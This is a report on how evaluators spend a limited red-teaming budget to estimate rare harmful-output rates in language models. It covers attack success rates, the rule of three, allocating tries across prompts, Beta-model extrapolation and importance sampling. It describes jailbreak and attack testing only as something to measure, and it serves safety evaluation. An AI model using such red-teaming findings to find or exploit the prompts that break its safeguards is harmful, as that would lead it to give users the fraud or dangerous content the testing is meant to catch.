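# Allocating a limited red-teaming budget to estimate rare harmful behaviour rates

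## What is a rare failure rate, and why does measuring one take so many queries?

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it behave harmfully, usually before its developer releases it. Testers write prompts or generate them with a program, send them to the model, and check the responses for things it should not produce, such as working instructions for a fraud. If the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with access to files or websites, they check the whole run. Some red-teaming produces only examples, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that evaluators increasingly use it to produce numbers as well, most often an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts that draw out the unwanted behaviour.

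Failure rates are hardest to measure for rare behaviours. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses will probably not appear in a test of 500, but it will occur about 100,000 times in a billion responses to similar requests.

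In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a chat assistant, and its evaluators have 1,000 prompts that ask in different ways for help defrauding bank customers. The assistant is the target model, the model whose failure rate they want to know. A failure is any response that contains a usable fraudulent message. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword-matching program or a second language model, decides whether each response is a failure. Real judges make mistakes, but this example assumes that the judge is always right. Each sampled response counts as one query (for an agent, each whole run does), and the evaluators can make at most 100,000 queries.

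The evaluators have reason to send the same prompt more than once. A language model usually picks each piece of its response at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so it may refuse a request 99 times and comply the hundredth. Suppose that, unknown to the evaluators, one of the 1,000 prompts produces a failure once in 20 tries, 50 others do so once in 1,000, and the remaining 949 fail so rarely that their rate is effectively zero.

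### Four quantities under one name

The per-prompt failure rate, written p_i for prompt i, is the probability that one response to that prompt is a failure. In the example, it takes the values 0.05, 0.001 and 0. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the same three components (a target model, a prompt and a judge) and reports that some prompts produced harmful responses only after 10,000 or more samples.

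The population failure rate is the average of the per-prompt rates over a stated distribution of prompts. Here the rates sum to 0.05 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 prompts gives 1 in 10,000. The single prompt with a rate of 0.05 accounts for half of all failures. The population rate depends on the list of prompts as well as the assistant, so a different list would give a different rate.

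The share of prompts that can fail at all is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%. This share is hard to define because a model that samples at random gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking nearly every prompt can fail. Evaluators therefore need a convention. Jones and colleagues define "behavior frequency" as the fraction of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a stated level. The more common convention is to try each prompt K times and count those that fail at least once. A prompt with failure rate p_i has probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^K of being counted, so the result depends heavily on K. For the unchanged assistant in the example, the expected share is 0.01% with one try per prompt, about 0.6% with a hundred and 5.1% with ten thousand.

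Published comparisons have overlooked differences in the number of tries per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that scored one attack method at 89% and a rival at 31%. Roughly, the first figure counted a prompt as broken if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second allowed one response per prompt. A prompt with a failure rate of 1% has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the difference in counting. The ranking of two methods can also change with K, the number of tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a method that did worse than another with one try but better with fifteen.

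The worst prompt's failure rate is 1 in 20, five hundred times the population rate. The worst prompt's rate is the one to worry about if one person can find that prompt and send it repeatedly. Jones and colleagues define their version, worst-query risk, as the highest per-prompt rate among n sampled prompts. This figure tends to rise with n because a larger sample has more chances to include a bad prompt, so a worst-case rate is hard to interpret without its n.

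Two of these quantities are easy to confuse, as a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic shows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so this 1.2% is the share of prompts that failed at least once in five tries, not the failure rate per response. The rate per response is more relevant to users, who receive single responses, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

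Each quantity calls for a different way of spending the budget.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the queries go |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt failure rate | 0, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20 | Repeated tries on that prompt |
| Population failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | Prompts drawn at random from the stated distribution |
| Share of prompts that can fail | 51 in 1,000 | Many tries on many prompts, especially those with no failure yet |
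| Rate of the worst prompt | 1 in 20 | A few tries everywhere, then most of the rest on the prompts that fail oftenest |

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation drew a similar distinction earlier. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any input that makes the system fail, finding the most likely such input, and computing the probability of failure. A search for any failure can stop once it finds one, but computing the probability also requires accounting for all the cases in which the system didn't fail.

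In the example, an evaluator skilled at finding weak spots might go straight to the worst prompt, and 59 tries would then give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Finding a failure would help the company repair the fault, but it would provide almost no information about the population rate, since the evaluator chose the prompt because it looked bad. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this kind of red-teaming as a sort of "existence proof" and criticize the comparisons people make using attack success rates.

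The search for hidden failures falls between the two tasks. Hidden failures are prompts that produce no failure in the first few tries but do under further sampling. If the evaluators divide their budget evenly, at 100 tries per prompt, each of the fifty prompts with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of showing a failure, so about 45 of them will look clean. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats choosing which clean-looking prompts to sample further as a ranking problem that doesn't require estimating each prompt's rate first. A good ranking can help evaluators find hidden failures without giving them a rate to report.

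### The error of naive sampling

Naive sampling estimates a failure rate by drawing n responses from the target model as it is, counting the failures and dividing by n. The true rate, p, is p_i if every query uses the same prompt and the population failure rate if each query uses a fresh random prompt. Each draw scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

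For a rare failure this absolute error is a poor guide. Being off by 1 in 10,000 hardly matters when the true rate is 20%, and it matters a great deal when the true rate is itself 1 in 10,000. The better measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by the true rate:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on how many failures the evaluators collect, and when failures are rare, collecting enough of them takes many queries. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, which takes a million queries at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

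The evaluators in the example have a tenth of that many queries. They can expect ten failures and a relative error of 32%. If they see exactly ten, a 95% confidence interval for the population rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. That may be precise enough for a decision about release, but it would not show whether a later version of the assistant had cut the rate by a third. Halving the error would take four times as many queries, and measuring a failure ten times rarer at the same precision would take ten times as many. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and call naive sampling infeasible there. By the formula, 10% precision takes ten million queries at the highest of those rates and a hundred billion at the lowest.

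With too few queries, the possible estimates are also far apart relative to the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 queries produce no failures 37% of the time, and the estimate is zero. Otherwise there is at least one failure, so the estimate is at least 1 in 10,000. Parulekar and Liu treat estimates of exactly zero as a separate problem, since two of the standard scores for comparing estimators of rare events are undefined at zero.

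### What a clean result proves

Evaluations often find no failures, and developers like to publish that result. If each query independently has probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or roughly 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 520 queries has a 5% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 queries and 95% with 30,000. A 95% chance of finding one failure takes about a thirtieth as many queries as measuring the rate to 10% precision.

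The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean result, meaning no events in n tries. The bound is the largest p at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p the left side is close to −np, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, with the condition that n should exceed 30.

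*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the 1983 examples. An old contrast agent, a substance radiologists give to patients, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. That limit is twelve times the old agent's known risk, so on this evidence alone the new agent could be far worse.

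Winkler and colleagues object to using the bound as an estimate. They prefer to start with a prior, a probability distribution for the risk before the new data come in. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the same 167 patients give an expected risk of 0.022% and a 95% bound of 0.11%. Evaluators could do the same with results from an earlier version of a model, but much of the reassurance would then come from assuming that the new version resembles the old one, which is often what is being tested. Priors meant to carry no information don't solve this, because in the contrast-agent example the bound ranged from nearly zero to 1.8% depending on which one was used. The rule of three is crude, but its assumptions are few and easy to state.

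With a fixed budget, even the most informative test result can shift the odds between two hypotheses only so far, a limit Kaur calls the test's evidential ceiling. The calculation divides the probability of a clean result (no failures) under an elevated failure rate by its probability under an acceptable one. If this likelihood ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way. For 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

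The same 520 prompts are much better at distinguishing between higher rates. Seeing no failures shifts the odds between 1% and 0.5% towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. A single failure would also favour the lower rate, since a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. Safety benchmarks are therefore informative down to a rate that anyone can compute beforehand, so Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

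To find that rate, Kaur caps the budget at 100,000 trials, takes the acceptable rate to be half the elevated one, and counts a clean result as informative if it at least halves the odds of the elevated rate. Clean results then stop being informative when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This boundary depends on the choice of thresholds, some more than others. Setting the acceptable rate to zero lowers it only to about 0.7 in 100,000, whereas requiring a tenfold shift in the odds raises it to 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur would derive the required shift from the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay should require a hundredfold shift. At an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 92,000 clean trials, which is just within the budget of the evaluators in the example.

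All of this assumes that trials are approximately independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and the outcomes of such prompts tend to be correlated. By Kaur's approximation, if the correlation is 0.1 within families of 25 prompts, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The boundary also depends on how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide the same evidence at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence. The whole campaign counts as one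 trial, even if the tester sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply. This evidence helps evaluators judge whether a model is safe or unsafe, but it doesn't give them a failure rate. They also need to measure the campaign's two success rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

### What access the evaluator has

Methods that improve on naive sampling differ in how much access to the target model they need. Many outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the responses. That is enough for naive sampling and for best-arm identification, a family of methods for dividing tries among competing options to find the one that fails most often. It can also be enough for rare-event estimation, if the evaluators build the other tools it requires. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied excessive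 consumption of computing resources, which varies by degree and so can be searched for gradually. They used a second model to generate a defined distribution of prompts and steered their queries towards progressively more severe responses. They report probabilities for ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from as few as 200 evaluations. These probabilities hold for the distribution of prompts that the second model produces.

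Some evaluators can also obtain token probabilities, which the target model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and use them to compute how likely a particular harmful response is without waiting for it to appear. Jones and colleagues did this for most of their experiments, using a single pass through the model for each response scored. They acknowledge, though, that the probability of one specific text may not reflect the chance of a useful harmful answer in some other wording. Importance sampling also needs these probabilities. It draws responses from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each response to account for how likely the target model was to produce it.

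Full access means having the model's weights, which are its internal parameters, and therefore its activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading and writing. Angell and colleagues need the weights because they build their altered distribution by changing the target model's activations. They leave a version that uses token probabilities instead to future work. Parulekar and Liu also work on activations, using a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common steps. Developers have full access to their own models, and anyone has it to models with published weights. An outside evaluator testing a commercial model usually gets the text and sometimes a few token probabilities.

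## Should queries go to more prompts or to more tries on each prompt?

An estimate of the population failure rate can be wrong because the evaluators happened to draw unusually safe or unusually dangerous prompts, or because those prompts happened to produce unusually few or many failures when tried. New prompts reduce both errors, while more tries on the same prompts reduce only the second. But writing a new prompt may cost much more than resending an old one.

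### The variance of the estimate

Suppose the evaluators draw K prompts at random from the stated distribution, try each one n times, and divide the number of failures by Kn. (From here on, K counts prompts and not tries.) Let V be the variance of the per-prompt failure rates across the distribution, and let W be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single try on a given prompt. The fraction of failures on one randomly drawn prompt has variance V + W/n, where V comes from the choice of prompt and W/n from the luck of n independent tries. Averaging over K independent prompts divides this by K:

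variance = V/K + W/(Kn)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for language model benchmarks. In his example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice V. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because V/K remains. He also warns against treating all Kn answers as independent when calculating the standard error. The safe method is to average the tries on each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages.

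If only queries count towards the budget, then B = Kn and the variance is (nV + W)/B. This is smallest at n = 1, so every query should go to a new prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic. However, even the best split can't do better than naive sampling. OpenAI estimates how common behaviours are by running its models on prompts that resemble real use, and Eshra and colleagues note that this approach loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

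Now suppose that each new prompt costs as much as c queries, perhaps because a specialist has to write and check it. The budget then pays for K = B/(c + n) prompts, and the variance is

(V + W/n)(c + n)/B = (cV + W + nV + cW/n)/B

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when nV = cW/n, which gives

best n = √(cW/V)

The best number of tries per prompt doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so any extra queries should go to more prompts, with the same number of tries on each.

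For example, suppose the per-prompt rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density, with parameters α and β, is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The mean is α/(α + β), and W/V equals α + β. For a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution this ratio is 4.4, so if each new prompt uses as much of the budget as 25 queries, the best number of tries per prompt is √(25 × 4.4) ≈ 10. Five or twenty tries would raise the variance by only about 10%, whereas one or a hundred would more than double it.

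The mean of that distribution is 9%, so its failures are not rare. The bank-fraud example is closer to the problem of estimating rare failure rates. Suppose the company's 1,000 prompts are a sample from a much larger pool with the same mix of rates, including one prompt in 1,000 that fails once in 20 tries. Then V is 2.54 in a million, W is 97.5 in a million, and W/V is about 38. With a budget of 100,000 queries, the relative error of the estimated rate is as follows.

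| Tries per prompt | Relative error if prompts are free | Relative error if each prompt costs 25 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 161% |
| 31 | 42% | 56% |
| 100 | 59% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 162% | 164% |

The formula is hard to use because nobody knows V beforehand, and when failures are rare V depends mostly on the few worst prompts. In the example, a pilot study of 200 prompts would have an 82% chance of including none of the prompts that fail once in 20 tries. In that case, even if the evaluators measured every other rate perfectly, they would put W/V at about 1,050 and choose 160 tries per prompt instead of 31, which would nearly double the variance of their estimate. Pilot studies of rare failures will tend to err towards too few prompts.

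### When the prompt set is fixed

The calculation changes if the company only wants to know the rate for its 1,000 prompts. The choice of prompts then adds no sampling error, so V/K disappears and the variance is W/(Kn). With 100 tries on each prompt, the relative error is 31%. If the company instead treats its prompts as a sample from the larger pool, the same 100,000 responses give a relative error of 59%. The 31% error is for a narrower claim, which covers only the prompts on the list.

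If the evaluators test only K of the N prompts on the list, part of the sampling error returns, at roughly (V/K)(1 − K/N). They should therefore try every prompt once before repeating any, unless some prompts use much more of the budget than others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first, then new wordings once all 200 available questions were in use. A simpler plan, which asked each question once in a single wording, stopped improving at that point.

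Once every prompt has had some tries, splitting tries equally no longer gives the most precise estimate. *Position* (2025) recommends running a pilot round, then allocating tries in proportion to each prompt's standard deviation. This is risky when most prompts have shown no failures yet.

### Predicting many tries from few

The best split is different again if evaluators want to know the share of prompts that would fail at least once in, say, 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues developed SABER, which predicts this share from far fewer tries. They assume that per-prompt failure rates follow a Beta distribution and that tries on the same prompt are independent.

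1. Try each prompt n times and count its failures.
2. Find the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. A prompt with no failures in 100 tries then counts as evidence of a low rate, not as proof of a zero rate.
3. Calculate the chance that a random prompt produces no failure in N tries, which is the average of (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution. For large N this chance is close to a constant times N^(−α).

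The most accurate version avoids calculating the constant by starting from the share that the evaluators have already measured:

share with no failure in N tries = share with no failure in n tries × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.4, each tenfold increase in tries reduces the share of prompts without a failure to about 40% of what it was. So if 26% of prompts have produced no failure in 100 tries, the method predicts that about 10% will have produced none in 1,000.

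Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. For each combination, they collected 10,000 tries per request to establish the true answer, then gave SABER a random 100 of them. Its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it used each request's observed rate, and so predicted that a request with no failures in 100 tries would never fail. In one combination, the true share was 92.6%, the baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

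SABER mostly underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error. It predicted too low a share in nine of the twelve combinations and too high a share in two, and Feng and colleagues list this bias as a problem for future work. Failures in these tests were also common compared with the rare behaviours this report is about. Even in the combination with the lowest fitted average, a single try succeeded about 3% of the time, three hundred times as often as in the bank-fraud example.

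In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had earlier fitted a Beta distribution in the same way to harmful requests from AdvBench and to mathematics and programming problems. They also gave more tries to the items with the fewest successes so far. Their predictions were more accurate than those of two older methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They could not separate the benefit of the uneven tries from that of the better fit on their real data, but in simulations the uneven tries helped most when a few items were much harder than the rest.

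Feng and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of queries when prompts are free. For true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4 and a budget of 10,000 queries, they estimated α most precisely with about 10 tries on each of 1,000 prompts. For β, the best number was about 5 tries per prompt. The match with the 10 tries calculated above is a coincidence, because repeated tries were worthwhile in that calculation only because prompts were expensive. In this case, repeated tries are needed to show how failure rates vary between prompts. A single try on each prompt would reveal only the average rate, which many combinations of α and β can produce.

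Their results on real data are less decisive. With about 800 queries, 10 tries on each of 80 HarmBench requests gave an average error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 for 5 tries on each of the 159 requests and 3.46 for 20 tries on each of 40. With about 8,000 queries, the average errors of the three splits they tried differed by barely a tenth of a point, and the split that used every request had the lowest error.

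### The shape near zero

After many tries, the prompts without a failure are the ones with the lowest rates, so a long-range prediction depends on how many prompts have rates close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the expected share of prompts without a failure shrinks as a power of the number of tries only if the density of per-prompt rates follows a power law near zero, as a Beta distribution always does. But rates near zero are the hardest to measure. With 100 tries per prompt, evaluators can count the prompts that never failed, but they can't tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

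Assuming that failure rates follow a Beta distribution can shift the estimate by several percentage points. Under a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, 12% of prompts have rates below 1 in 1,000, and about 96% of all prompts fail at least once in 10,000 tries. If that 12% could not fail at all, the share would be 88%. If they all had a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, it would be almost 100%. An evaluation with 10 tries on each of 1,000 prompts could not distinguish these three cases, because the low-rate prompts would produce, on average, between zero and about one failure in total. A 95% confidence interval based on the Beta model would not reflect the difference, because it covers uncertainty about α and β but not about whether a Beta distribution is the right model.

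The average failure rate hardly changes, because prompts with such low rates contribute almost nothing to it. The problem matters only for questions about many tries, such as how many prompts an attacker with a large budget could eventually break.

Feng and colleagues found that the Beta model fit acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, the checks gave borderline results or showed too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1. The prediction was still close in two of them, but the third had the largest error of the twelve, at 6 points. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every HarmBench request in their data eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B. That model therefore lacked the expected concentration of rates near zero, and its overall success rate rose faster than a power law would predict. To fit their other data, they needed an extra parameter for the maximum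 rate, because most of the distributions ended at a rate such as 1% or 10%, while a standard Beta curve extends to 100%. Adding that parameter didn't improve Kazdan and colleagues' predictions.

More queries of the same kind won't necessarily solve the problem. Kazdan and colleagues show that, as tries on a fixed set of items increase, their estimate settles on the value given by the best-fitting Beta curve, which may not be the true one. They checked their estimates against 10,000 tries per item, so they could not test anything that depends on rates below 1 in 10,000. A Beta model also implies that every prompt will eventually fail, whereas in the bank-fraud example the share of prompts that fail stops rising at 5.1%. Feng and colleagues derive a version that allows for prompts that never fail, but they don't test it, and evaluators would have to estimate how many such prompts there are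 from the same uninformative zero counts.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared five Beta distributions as starting assumptions and found that the choice mattered most at small budgets. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, an adaptive rule had sampled only 51% of the prompts after an average of two queries per prompt, so the estimates for the other 49% came entirely from the starting assumption.

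### From an evaluation to a deployment

SABER predicts what happens when people try the same prompts more often. But a deployment also brings new prompts, and the worst of them will probably produce harmful behaviour at a higher rate than any in the evaluation. Predicting how much higher requires estimating the upper end of the distribution of per-prompt rates.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate that upper end using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They turn each per-prompt rate into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ becomes close to a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high enough. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the worst of D prompts, they set the share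 to 1/D and solve for the score:

ψ = −(log D + b)/a

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the highest failure rate by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 10^(−6) and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10^(−4). The exponent has been divided by 1.5, from −6 to −4. The method predicts an exponent of −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, a rate of about 1 in 460, and −1.78 for the worst of 100,000, about 1 in 60. A model whose worst prompt fails once in 10,000 tries in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts could therefore have a prompt that fails once in 60 tries when it is deployed on 100,000.

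Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the evaluation set, and forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In the summary Anthropic published, they report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings in the main experiment, the figure was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value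 method.

For a deployment of 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from 2.15 orders of magnitude to 1.29. The method did better at forecasting the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a high threshold from evaluation sets in which no prompts, or almost none, exceeded it. Its average error on that task was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the bell curve.

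Most of these tests used a proxy for harm: the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, which contained harmful information. To check whether the method also works when other wordings count, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku (500 responses for some substances) and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The highest rates often followed the expected line, with some noise, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst rate would exceed 50%. The average error in the worst rate was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these rates were much higher than in the other tests, since the lowest nonzero rate measurable with 100 responses is 1%.

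That check took at least a million queries, ten times the budget in the bank-fraud example. Evaluators who can only read responses will rarely be able to measure enough per-prompt rates this way. Angell and colleagues have since made similar forecasts from rates estimated by importance sampling.

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between more prompts and better ones. A tester with a fixed budget can have prompts written by a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or by a stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The tester tries a few hundred prompts from each model, fits a line to each set, and uses the lines to forecast the worst prompt each model would be expected to find if given the remaining budget. Over 223 settings, choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent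 winner. The 79% success rate in the published summary applies only to cases where the two worst rates differed by more than a factor of 100. A wrong choice matters most in those cases, but a tester doesn't know beforehand whether a given case is one of them.

### A later test on real prompts

The prompts for each substance in these experiments all came from the same model following the same instruction. Real users' prompts are more varied, and a later test suggests that this variety matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the extreme-value method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word in eleven open-weight models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven. In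 one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three sources. First, the highest few scores in any sample are noisy, and with ten points this noise makes the usual way of fitting the line tend to overestimate. Second, the true curve may bend away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Third, the deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks, so the forecast reflects only the ordinary prompts and is too low. In a test they built to show this third effect, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

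If a kind of prompt is missing from the sample and has little in common with the ordinary prompts, neither fitting a curve to the ordinary prompts nor trying them more times can correct for its absence. Evaluators who suspect that such kinds exist should use their queries on prompts from new sources, even where the formula for the population rate would favour repeating the prompts they have, because the value of V in that formula leaves out whatever the sample has missed.

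## How does importance sampling cut the number of queries, and when does it mislead?

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal, an altered version of the target model that fails more often, and then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, dates the method's use for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding in 1950. For a single prompt, evaluators would follow these steps.

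1. Choose a proposal.
2. Sample n responses from it.
3. Have the judge decide which responses are failures.
4. Give each failure its importance weight, which is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless responses score zero.
5. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

If the proposal produces a failure a thousand times as often as the target model does, that failure therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. (Similar weights can correct for a filter that keeps items at random with known probabilities.) In the examples below, each draw from the proposal counts as one query, although the target model doesn't write the response.

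To see why the correction works, write P(x) for the probability of response x under the target model and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The expected score of one draw is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)
= Σ P(x) h(x) = p

where p is the prompt's failure rate. The proposal cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true rate.

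The cancellation fails wherever Q(x) is zero. The proposal must therefore be able to produce every failure the target model can, which statisticians call the support condition. If the target model sometimes fails in French and the proposal never writes French, the estimate will be too low however many responses the evaluators draw. A proposal built from a language model usually meets the condition, unless its sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. But a proposal that meets the condition can still make some failures so improbable that the evaluators will never draw them in practice.

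### What determines the error

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts, one for how seldom the proposal fails and one for how unevenly it raises different failures. In terms of relative error, their result is

relative error = √((1 − r + U)/(rn))

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and U measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. U is calculated by squaring each failure's share of all failures under the target model, dividing by its share under the proposal, adding up the results for all failures, and subtracting 1. If the proposal raises every failure's probability by the same factor, the shares don't change and U is zero.

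Suppose a prompt in the bank-fraud evaluation has a failure rate of 0.0001, and a proposal raises this to 0.2 by making every failure 2,000 times as likely. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. With 400 draws, the evaluators can expect 80 failures, which would give an estimate of 80 × 0.0005/400 = 0.0001. The relative error is √(0.8/(0.2 × 400)), or 10%. Naive sampling would need a million queries for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

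Some users of importance sampling divide by the sum of all the weights, including those of harmless responses, instead of by n. They have to do this when they know the probabilities only up to an unknown constant, but it works badly for rare events. Hesterberg used both methods to estimate a probability of 1% from 40 draws. Dividing by the sum of the weights gave a mean squared error about 60 times as large as dividing by n, and larger than that of naive sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a formula that implies the relative error of this version can't fall below about 2/√n, even with the best possible proposal, while dividing by n has no such limit.

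### The ideal proposal

The error formula gives zero when r is 1 and U is 0. A proposal with both properties produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target model:

Q*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p

The ideal sampling distribution is the target model's distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it has a weight equal to the failure rate p, so a single response would be enough to estimate p exactly.

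Evaluators can't use this proposal because its formula contains p, the number they are trying to find. They could sample from it without knowing p by querying the target model and discarding every harmless response, but at a rate of 0.0001 each response they kept would take an average of 10,000 queries. They also can't easily construct the proposal one token at a time. To choose the next token correctly, they would need to know how likely the response is to end in failure after each possible choice. Before the first token, that probability is p. Yang and colleagues point out that even GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, has about 10^47 possible responses of ten tokens, so summing over all of them is infeasible.

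In practice, evaluators choose from a family of proposals with adjustable settings. Angell and colleagues, for example, can vary how strongly they alter the target model's activations, how many tokens they sample before switching back to the unaltered model, and how much of the unaltered model they mix in at each token. A common way to choose such settings is the cross-entropy method, which searches for the proposal Q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ideal proposal Q*. This divergence is the average of log(Q*(x)/Q(x)) over responses x drawn from Q*.

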